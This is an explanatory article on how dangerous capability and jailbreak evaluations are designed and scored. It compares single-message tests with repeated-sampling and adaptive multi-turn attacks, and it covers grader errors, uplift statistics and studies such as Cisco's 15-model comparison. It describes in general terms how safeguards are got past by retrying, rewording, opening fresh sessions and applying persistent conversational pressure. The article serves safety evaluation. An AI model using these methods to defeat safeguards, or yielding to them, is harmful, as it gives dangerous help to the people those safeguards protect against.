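# Single-message and adaptive multi-turn testing in dangerous capability evaluations

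## What a one-message test measures and what it leaves out

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people. The models tested are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

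Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers have to identify dangerous capabilities before they can make responsible decisions about a model's training, release and security, and that policymakers need the same information. Many large developers have since tied such decisions to test results in public safety policies. Zhang surveyed twelve developers' policies in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) and described them as nested if-then commitments, in which the developer adds safeguards or holds a model back if it crosses a stated capability threshold. A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a trained habit of refusing or a filter on its output. A score that is too low can therefore lead a developer to release a dangerous model, and one that is too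 high can lead it to hold back a useful one.

Some dangerous capability evaluations take weeks and involve dozens of people. In the simplest design, evaluators send a model one prompt and score its reply, or show a person one model-written message.

### The parts of the test

In a one-message test, the model replies to a set of prewritten prompts, each in a fresh conversation. A grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether each reply counts as a success, and the score is usually the share of successes. The meaning of that score depends almost entirely on what the prompts ask for and what the grader accepts.

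HarmBench is a refusal test. To build it, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that include an image, in categories such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. A method of attack turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the model under test replies, and a classifier (for most categories a smaller language model that the team trained for the job) labels the reply 1 for success or 0 for failure. The average of the labels is the attack success rate:

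attack success rate = replies labelled 1 ÷ prompts sent

The simplest method is just to state the request. Others use programs that search for a more effective prompt, sometimes over many rounds, so a HarmBench figure can reflect a lot of trial and error even though the classifier is given only the final reply. A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even if it produced computer code that does not work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule so that a model's incompetence would not be mistaken for good safeguards. The rule is sensible for a test of refusals, but the resulting rate doesn't measure whether the help was any good.

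The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a knowledge test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety released it in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that accompanied the release, describes 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 expert virologists, about experiments that go wrong at the laboratory bench. Many include images, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. In the version that developers commonly use, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must select every true one and no false one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), gives the scoring rule as

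accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

where N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit. Four statements allow fifteen possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so guessing earns very little.

Human experts also score low on the VCT. Its July 2026 revision has 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. On those 107, experts scored 21.1% and Beam scored 52%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that another open model scored roughly the same as the human experts on the VCT.

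Even a one-message test of persuasion needs human readers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues, and recruited 25,982 American adults. Some participants read a model's message, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then stated how far they agreed with a position on the issue. A model's score is how much more its readers agreed, on average, than the control group did. For a model of average size in the sample, the score was 5.77 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues hold that no model-only benchmark can replace human readers, because persuasiveness is a change in what people think.

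### Compliance, ability and uplift

Discussions of AI risk often confuse three quantities. Compliance is whether the model goes along with a request. Ability is whether what it supplies is correct and useful. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. HarmBench measures compliance, and the VCT mainly measures ability. The persuasion experiment measures an effect on people, but the size of that effect depends on the comparison. The models moved opinion by several points compared with no message, but none was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers' messages. Someone who could already write a competent paragraph would have gained little persuasive force from the model, though they might have saved time.

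A single score can also mix two of these quantities, what a model knows and whether it will answer. Reflection AI did not separate refusals from errors on the VCT, so a model that declined to answer would look like a model that did not know. It did separate them on World-Class Biology, another of its tests, which asks for free-form answers to research problems. Beam refused 4.9% of the time and was right in 39.8% of the attempts it did not refuse, or 37.9% of all attempts (0.951 × 0.398 ≈ 0.379). With so few refusals, the correction is small. But a model that refused half the questions would score half of what it could have scored by answering them all, and anyone who got past the refusals could obtain the other half of the correct answers.

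A highly capable model does not necessarily give its users uplift. Reflection AI also gave twenty people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for a hazardous piece of virology. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Both models score more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT, but seventeen of the twenty participants scored zero. The trial had no control group without a model, so it does not measure uplift directly, but a person who scores zero with a model could not have scored lower without one. However, a marking scheme that gives most people zero will also miss small gains.

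Interaction between the user and the model can raise or lower each quantity. Compliance may rise when a tester rephrases a refused request, or fall when a longer conversation reveals more of what the user wants. Reflection AI trained Beam on conversations that had already gone wrong so that it would learn to refuse the next harmful request. Ability may improve when someone points out an error, or suffer when an early error goes unnoticed and later answers build on it. On uplift, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that single-shot tests could underestimate or overestimate what people achieve with models. In their trial, novices with models often scored lower than the models alone, but on one benchmark the novices scored higher.

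### Putting a number on uplift

Suppose that 100 people attempt a task without the model and 10 succeed, while 20 of another 100 succeed with it. Call the two success rates p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.20. There are three common ways to express the uplift:

- The difference is p₁ − p₀ = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.
- The risk ratio is p₁ ÷ p₀ = 2.0.
- The odds ratio is [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)], which here is (20/80) ÷ (10/90) = 2.25.

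Odds are successes per failure. When a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the risk ratio. The two are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. For judging danger, the difference in success rates is often more useful than either ratio, because it gives how many extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts. Even a rise from one success in a million attempts to two has a risk ratio of 2.0. If nobody in the control group succeeds, which can easily happen on hard tasks, both ratios are undefined because calculating them requires dividing by zero.

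All three figures are hard to interpret without their margins of error. In the invented example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just above 0 to almost 20 percentage points, so two hundred participants are barely enough to show that the model helped at all.

The choice of measure causes confusion in practice. Zhang, Knight and their co-authors state that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. They label the interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval, and they report that accuracy rose from approximately 5% to over 17%. Those rounded figures give a risk ratio of about 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9, so 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio described as a risk ratio. The improvement is large on any of these measures, but the claim that gets repeated is "four times more accurate", which appears in nearly those words in Zhang's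 survey of safety policies.

### What one message leaves out

A one-message test leaves out what a person who seriously wanted to misuse a model would do after the first reply. If that reply failed, they would try again, and more tries can only raise the chance that at least one works. They would also adapt by asking about a step they did not follow, pasting in an error message, or taking the question to a different model.

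A one-message test also leaves out the user's skill, which can make the model look more helpful than it would be to a beginner. The virologist who wrote a question for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) already knew which details of the failed experiment mattered, described them in the right vocabulary and put the correct answers among the options. A beginner has to notice the problem, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. An expert user, though, might get more out of the model than any fixed prompt does.

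A one-message test also leaves out how the target responds. People argue back, and the defenders of a computer network may notice an intruder and respond. A static persuasive message cannot answer an objection, which is one reason *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned participants to either a fixed message or a conversation.

A one-message test also leaves out tools and physical work. Reflection AI ran its knowledge and refusal prompts without tools, whereas a real user can give a model web search or let it run code, so the test may understate how much the model could help. Leaving out physical work mostly has the opposite effect, because someone with a correct written answer still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Reflection AI lists all three among the things that even its five-hour trial did not capture.

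No fixed correction will turn a one-message score into an estimate of real risk, because the factors the test leaves out bias the score in opposite directions. The score tends to underestimate what a determined user could obtain with more attempts and better tools, but it tends to overestimate what unskilled users could do with what they obtain, especially when the physical task is difficult. Experiments are needed to measure the size of each effect.

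Reflection AI acknowledges that the VCT does not directly assess willingness to give harmful help, success in the laboratory or improvement in a user's performance. On BioTIER, a SecureBio test, Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk biology requests. Reflection AI similarly cautions that performance in a single turn (one message and the reply to it) does not show that a model will withstand an adversary who adapts over many turns.

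### Why the tests survive

One-message tests are cheap and fast. Reflection AI put the 107 text-only VCT questions to 13 models three times each, producing 4,173 replies, all marked by a fixed rule. Human experts get 15 to 30 minutes per VCT question, so one virologist would need about 27 to 54 hours to answer the whole set once. Hackenburg and colleagues needed nearly 26,000 people to compare 24 models on one message each.

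One-message tests are also repeatable because two models can receive exactly the same prompts, which helps when comparing this year's model with last year's. In a conversation, the tester's second message depends on the model's first reply, so no two models face quite the same test. Repeatability still takes some care. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the reply could by itself change the attack success rate by up to 30% under an older grading method that searched replies for set phrases. They fixed the length for all models and had them generate text without randomness in the wording.

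Habit is another reason testers rely on single messages. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. Nineteen concentrated on single-turn prompts. Three described multi-turn methods: one studied harmful requests spread across a conversation, one used a second model to draw a chatbot into contradicting itself, and one analysed how users had goaded a social chatbot into hate speech.

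The interviews partly explain why. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read, and another said that human evaluators were very hard to recruit. Some reused an older dataset because earlier papers had used it and they wanted a fair comparison, which is reasonable but keeps old designs in use. The participants knew that complying with a request is different from being able to fulfill it. One remarked that successful attacks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model may answer a dangerous question with inaccurate or made-up instructions. But none of the 22 had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red-teaming, and without them it is difficult to tell a dangerous answer from a fictional one.

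Three out of 22 is probably a poor guide to what the large developers do now. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students and only three came from industry. The recruiters looked for people with public datasets or papers and excluded work on security exploits. At least one interview seems to date from about the middle of 2024, because the participant said the field was a year and a half old, counting from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Reflection AI's report of November 2026 includes both one-message tests and tests of agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Its headline refusal rate, 88.9% of harmful requests, is an average over the turns of a conversation.

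## How the number of attempts changes a score

A one-message test leaves out the simplest way to get past a refusal, which is to send the same prompt again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

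P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 1% chance of complying on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.595, or about 60%, after 90 attempts and about 98% after 400.

The formula matters most where the user can recognise a success. A user can easily tell a refusal from an answer, but someone who asks a model the same virology question fifty times and gets six different answers may have the right one without knowing which it is. On a knowledge test, the chance of at least one correct reply is therefore an upper limit on what repetition alone gives a user who cannot check the answers.

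### Why one score cannot predict the curve

A test score is an average over many requests, so different sets of requests can have the same score. In set A below, all 100 requests succeed 1% of the time. In set B, 10 requests succeed 10% of the time and the other 90 never do.

| Attempts per request | Set A: requests with a success | Set B: requests with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 10 | about 7 |
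| 90 | about 60 | about 10 |
| 400 | about 98 | about 10 |

Both sets score 1% on a single attempt. A third set, in which one request always succeeds and 99 never do, would also score 1%, however many attempts were made. A one-attempt score of 1% can therefore lead to anything from 1% to 60% after 90 independent attempts. Putting the average score into the formula gives the top of that range, because any variation in difficulty between requests lowers the final score.

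Real success rates can fall well below those the formula gives. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the developer's published test report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on attacks that try to make the model follow an outsider's instructions. In one setting without added safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula gives 98% after only 20 attempts. The gap is probably because some test cases were much harder than others.

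Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from repeated attacks on several commercial models with 159 HarmBench requests. Each individual request followed the formula, but for most models the average success rate over all requests approached 100% far more slowly. They proved that how this average behaves after many attempts depends on how many requests have a success chance close to zero. A single attempt gives almost no information about those requests, because a request with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a request with a one-in-a-million chance would both almost always be refused.

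Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the same average success rate on one attempt can accompany different shares of requests that succeed at least once over many attempts. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, most of which varied how randomly the model chose its words, and collected 49 replies per request under each setting. The average success rate for one reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

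More attempts can raise a score greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests, never altered, to five small open-weight models. When each model replied once per request, without randomness, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%. After 10,000 random replies per request, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply was 74.0% for Llama, 63.9% for Qwen and 27.1% for Phi-4, a spread that could not have been predicted from the first scores.

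Rankings of attack methods can change after far fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same odds. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, say outright that this excludes methods in which later attempts use the results of earlier ones. An adaptive tester reads the refusal and changes the next message. The general version is

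P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first failed, p₃ the chance for the third given two failures, and so on. A tester who learns from failure pushes these numbers up. They may also go down, for instance if the tester stays in one conversation and the model becomes more suspicious. Only an experiment can show which happens, and the evidence from paired single-turn and multi-turn tests comes in the next section.

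A falling success rate doesn't prove that the model is adapting, though. In set B, a tester who picks a request at random has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt. After 20 failed attempts at that request, it is probably one of the 90 that never succeed, so the chance on the next attempt is only about 0.13%, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Grader errors add up in the same way

More attempts per request give a grader more chances to mark a failed reply as a success. If the grader wrongly passes a fraction f of failed replies and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f at 1% and 50 attempts per request, that is 39.5%. The grader could therefore report successful attacks on about two in five requests even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

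If a grader catches only half of the real successes, a true rate of 1% per attempt is measured as 0.5%, and the total after 90 attempts is measured as 36% instead of 60%. That gap eventually closes with more attempts, but false successes keep accumulating, so long runs tend to raise the reported rate.

They also make the late successes less trustworthy. Suppose that a request has a true success chance a on each attempt. Among the replies that the grader passes, the false share is

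(1 − a)f ÷ [a + (1 − a)f]

With f at 1%, the false share is about 8% for a request that truly succeeds 10% of the time, 50% for one that succeeds 1% of the time, and 91% for one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. Easy requests succeed early, so those that first pass after hundreds of attempts are mostly hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relation for mathematical problems. Human experts in that study re-marked solutions that an automatic checker had passed, and the false share rose with the number of attempts needed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same for code that passed its tests but had hidden bugs. Further attempts do more harm than good if a false success does enough damage, as it would for a would-be attacker who spends scarce materials on a wrong answer.

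Both of those results come from ordinary problem-solving. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined attacks against safeguards, comparing automated graders with human labels. The graders substantially overstated the success rate, and false positives disproportionately raised the scores of methods that rely on many attempts.

In the 10,000-reply experiment, a grader with a false-positive rate of just one in 10,000 would record at least one false success on 63% of requests. False positives probably don't explain most of Llama's result, because the same grader found a harmful reply from Olmo-3-7B, another of the five models, to only 17.9% of requests. Unless the grader errs far more often on Llama's replies than on Olmo's, false positives account for at most about 18 of Llama's 74 points.

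### Fifty requests and three graders

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026) tested the effects of the number of attempts and the choice of grader together. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards. They ran eight attack methods against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B on the same 50 harmful requests, and graded the results in three ways. The first grader searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted a success if it found none. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which checked whether each reply was a refusal and then rated how specific and convincing it was.

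One of the eight methods ranked first when the phrase search scored the replies, with a 96.0% success rate, and last when Qwen3-30B scored them, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this method and found that 31 merely restated the request, without refusing or helping.

The number of attempts mattered as much. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the grader, one method scored 32% with a single reply per request, while a second scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. Nguyen and colleagues then gave both methods at most five replies, which reversed the ranking. The first rose to 66% and the second, cut to a single search, fell to 16%. Equalising the number of replies also removed four of the second method's five starting points, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

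In the last experiment, the researchers used no attack method and sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times, at the default randomness of a widely used program for running models. With a single attempt, the success rate had been zero under all three graders. With 100 attempts, it was 100% under the phrase search, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One author's informal reading of the replies gave about 42%. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

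Scores of 0% from one attempt per request and 50% from 100 attempts per request can be consistent. If each of 50 requests had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, about half would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, but a single pass through all 50 would produce no successes about 70% of the time. A score of 0 out of 50 on a single pass is therefore weak evidence that a model reliably refuses.

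The study is small, and its three models are far weaker than current ones. Two of them date from 2023. The researchers did not repeat the complete experiment or run significance tests, and nobody had checked how accurately Qwen3-30B graded these replies. Some of the attack methods also used Qwen3-30B to write or select prompts, which may have favoured them when the same model did the grading. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the gap between graders is too wide to be due to chance, and repeated attempts give any model that answers with some randomness more chances to produce a reply that counts as a success.

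### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition failing is an influential paper that reported a score of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from collecting 392 replies per request and picking the most promising, while the 31% came from only one reply per request. If a request has at least a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 replies give at least a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

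An attack method should at least outperform sending the same prompt repeatedly. When the team sent 160 unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published methods had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The graders were not identical, and at such settings some of the 83% may be incoherent text that the grader wrongly counted as a success. Still, much of the success credited to attack methods may come from repeated attempts.

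The second condition depends on the prompts and the grader. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A high success rate on such prompts is little evidence of danger.

Even equally accurate graders can distort a comparison. For one attempt per request,

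reported rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

where s is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f is its false-positive rate. Take two models that both truly fail on half of all requests. If the grader has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first model's replies, it reports 46%. If it has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second's, it reports 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the second model looks clearly less safe.

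### Forecasting rare failures

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so several groups have tried to predict the score after many attempts from a short run. Simply putting each request's observed success rate into the formula fails on the requests that matter most, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated success chance of zero, however many attempts follow.

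Feng and colleagues instead estimate how the success chances are spread across the whole set of requests, including those too small to observe. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes. If R(n) is the measured rate after n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

R(N) = 1 − [1 − R(n)] × (n/N)^α

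where α comes from the fit and is smaller when more requests have chances close to zero. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. In twelve combinations of attack method, model and grader, forecasts from 100 attempts missed the actual rate at 1,000 by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious approach missed by 12.04. The "actual" rate was itself the automated grader's verdict, however, so the forecasts reproduce whatever errors the grader makes.

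Kazdan and colleagues use a similar fit and devote more of their attempts to the hardest requests, because whether a request has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt hardly affects the curve after many attempts.

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of rare harmful replies by altering a copy of the model so that it gives them more often. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original was to produce it compared with the copy. A harmful reply that the copy is 1,000 times more likely to give than the original counts as one-thousandth of a harmful reply. The method can estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, a sample in which the unaltered model would usually produce no harmful replies. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

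Developers also have to consider millions of different prompts, each sent once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a few hundred prompts was to produce a harmful output about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They fitted a line through the ten riskiest and extended it to predict how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set was to produce such an output. With 100 to 1,000 test prompts and up to 90,000 to predict, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information.

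All of these forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the tested ones. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance of a harmful reply often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about one in a million to 19%. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that users do not adapt, and note that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model.

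## What changes when the tester can respond to the model

A tester who sends a model the same prompt a hundred times is relying on chance variation in its replies. Reading each reply before writing the next message also lets the tester learn from it, because a refusal may hint at what the model objected to and a poor answer may show what it misunderstood. Staying in one conversation changes the model's input too, since a language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies.

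Some notation helps to keep these two effects apart. Let the chance of success on attempt k be

p(mₖ, hₖ)

where mₖ is the tester's message and hₖ is the earlier conversation that the model reads along with it. In plain retrying, the message stays the same and the history stays empty, so p never changes and the formula for repeated attempts applies. A tester who learns from a reply but then opens a new conversation changes only the message. A tester who carries on in the same conversation changes both. Either change can lower p as well as raise it.

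### Adapting with the same number of attempts

In most comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn tests, the multi-turn tester gets more attempts, which mixes the effect of adapting with the effect of retrying. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, kept the number of attempts equal. They set one language model to attack another that was doing a routine job, such as reviewing code or writing up a meeting. An attack succeeded if the target's output broke a rule for that job, for example by revealing a password. Every attacker had up to 15 attempts, each in a fresh session. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. Attackers with no such record succeeded in none of 36 trials (540 attempts).

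The experiment is small and covers only three jobs, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit depended heavily on the attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 achieved two, with 18 trials each. A weak automated tester may therefore find far less than a skilled person would, because it can't make good use of the feedback.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues varied whether the target remembered earlier attempts. When the instructions told the attacker that the target would not remember, 31 of 54 trials succeeded (57.4%) against a target that started afresh each time, and 17 of 54 (31.5%) against a target that did remember, for which the instructions were wrong. Under instructions written for a target with a memory, the order was reversed, with 8 successes out of 54 when the target remembered and 2 when it did not, though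 these counts are too small to rely on.

The attacker did best when it could learn from every reply while the target had no record of earlier exchanges. Real users can create the same conditions by opening a new chat for each attempt. A test that limits the tester to one long conversation may therefore understate what a persistent user could obtain.

Safeguards can still weaken over long conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) used a second model to play a persistent adversarial user against three open-weight models. The share of safe replies was 85–100% at the first turn, 38–61% by turn 11 and 15–44% by turn 101. Independent retries alone would not produce this decline, because they would leave the share of safe replies unchanged. However, the study used only two harmful prompts, and an automated classifier did all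 the grading.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The largest recent comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the networking and security company Cisco. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Closed models are those whose developers sell access without releasing the files. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in all. The multi-turn part consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

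Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table lists nine of the 15 models, including the eight whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
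| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The two Grok entries are the same model with reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on, so that the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the multi-turn rate by 44.83 points and the single-turn rate by about 10. Because both versions faced the same tests, this is one of the study's firmer results. A safety score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting.

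The drops for Amazon's three Nova models were a new result. An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), found higher rates for multi-turn attacks than for single-turn attacks on all eight open-weight models tested. The averages were 64.21% for multi-turn attacks and 13.11% for single-turn attacks. The paper describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures give a range of about 1.7 to 8.5 times.

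Chang concluded from the 2026 results that single-turn scores show how a model performs in "scenarios that attackers don't use", as she told Help Net Security for *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. This is a strong conclusion, and the Nova results don't fit it well. An attacker who found that 64% of single prompts worked on Nova Lite, against 29% of multi-turn attacks, would have good reason to use single prompts.

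### Why the gap is hard to interpret

GPT-5.4's ninefold increase can be attributed to the attacker's ability to adapt only if the single-turn and multi-turn tests were otherwise the same. Conley and Chang never say that the two tests used the same requests or allowed the same number of attempts. Cisco states in its summary that every model faced the same banks of prompts, which supports comparing models on one kind of test but not comparing the two kinds of test. The gap therefore fails the first condition that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing success rates, which is that it must make sense to compare the quantities.

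The two rates also count different things. The single-turn rate is the share of prompts that succeeded, while the multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and a conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. Someone seeking harmful help mostly cares whether the conversation produces it at all, and the share of conversations with at least one success could be much higher than the share of successful attacks. If every conversation contained the average number of attacks, Nova Lite's 28.87% could mean that every attack succeeded in about 29% of conversations and none succeeded in the rest, or that every conversation included at least one success. In the second case, Nova Lite's apparent drop would become a rise if the attacks in each conversation all pursued the same request.

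Counting attacks also makes the results look more precise than they are. Conley and Chang calculate margins of error as though every attack were an independent trial. With about 466 attacks per model, the margin for GPT-5.4 is about 4 points either way. But attacks in one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the sample would effectively be about 97 conversations and the margin almost 9 points. GPT-5.4's increase would still be clear, but the order of the seven models between 11.16% and 16.20% would mean very little.

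The content of the requests is a bigger problem for anyone interested in dangerous capabilities. In the single-turn test, attacks succeeded most often on hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). A model's willingness to swear doesn't show whether it could help someone make a weapon. Conley and Chang report success by content type but not what share of the prompts each type made up, so a reader cannot remove the irrelevant prompts and recalculate the success rate. The mix could matter a great deal, because multi-turn success ranged from 3.70% on requests about bomb threats to 61.33% on requests about murder, though each of those categories had no more than 75 attacks across all 15 models.

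Cisco's researchers also chose some prompts for their high success rate, and Conley and Chang took the success labels from existing records without rechecking them. The tests were meant to measure models without added filters. But when Cisco launched its public leaderboard of such scores, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley acknowledged that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot switch off. If that happened here, some of the differences between models' scores come from the providers' filters.

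Cisco sells AI security products, including one that it says these findings help inform, and its summary concludes that protection has to come from outside the model. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, but not to dismiss the figures. Conley and Chang also published the Nova results, which complicate the case for Cisco's products.

### Closer comparisons

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared the same attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form. The average success rate was 21.0% for single-turn attacks and 24.1% for multi-turn attacks, although many individual attacks worked in only one form. The models are old, but the small average gap suggests that differences in content and effort may account for a good part of the larger gaps elsewhere.

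An average can also hide where the advantage comes from. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether a model handling payments would make unauthorized transfers. At three of the test's levels, multi-turn attacks produced 130 such transfers in 34,913 tries and single-turn attacks produced 10 in 36,637, a ratio of almost 14. One category of attack accounted for 112 of the 130. Without that category, the ratio drops to about two, based on only 18 multi-turn and 9 single-turn transfers.

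Model rankings seem to depend on the kind of test, as Cisco also found. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between models' single-turn and multi-turn safety scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. One model rose from sixth on the single-turn test to first on the multi-turn test, while another fell from third to eighth. A developer that uses a single-turn test to choose the safer of two models will often choose correctly, but not reliably.

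*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known early result. Human testers working in conversation had success rates above 70% on HarmBench against defences for which the reported success rates of automated single-turn attacks were in single digits. The comparison changed both who attacked, from programs to people, and how, from single messages to conversations. A third condition, with the same people and the same time but only one message per conversation, would have separated the two effects. The difference in success rate between this condition and the automated attacks would have measured mostly human skill, and any further gain in the conversation condition would have measured the value of follow-up turns.

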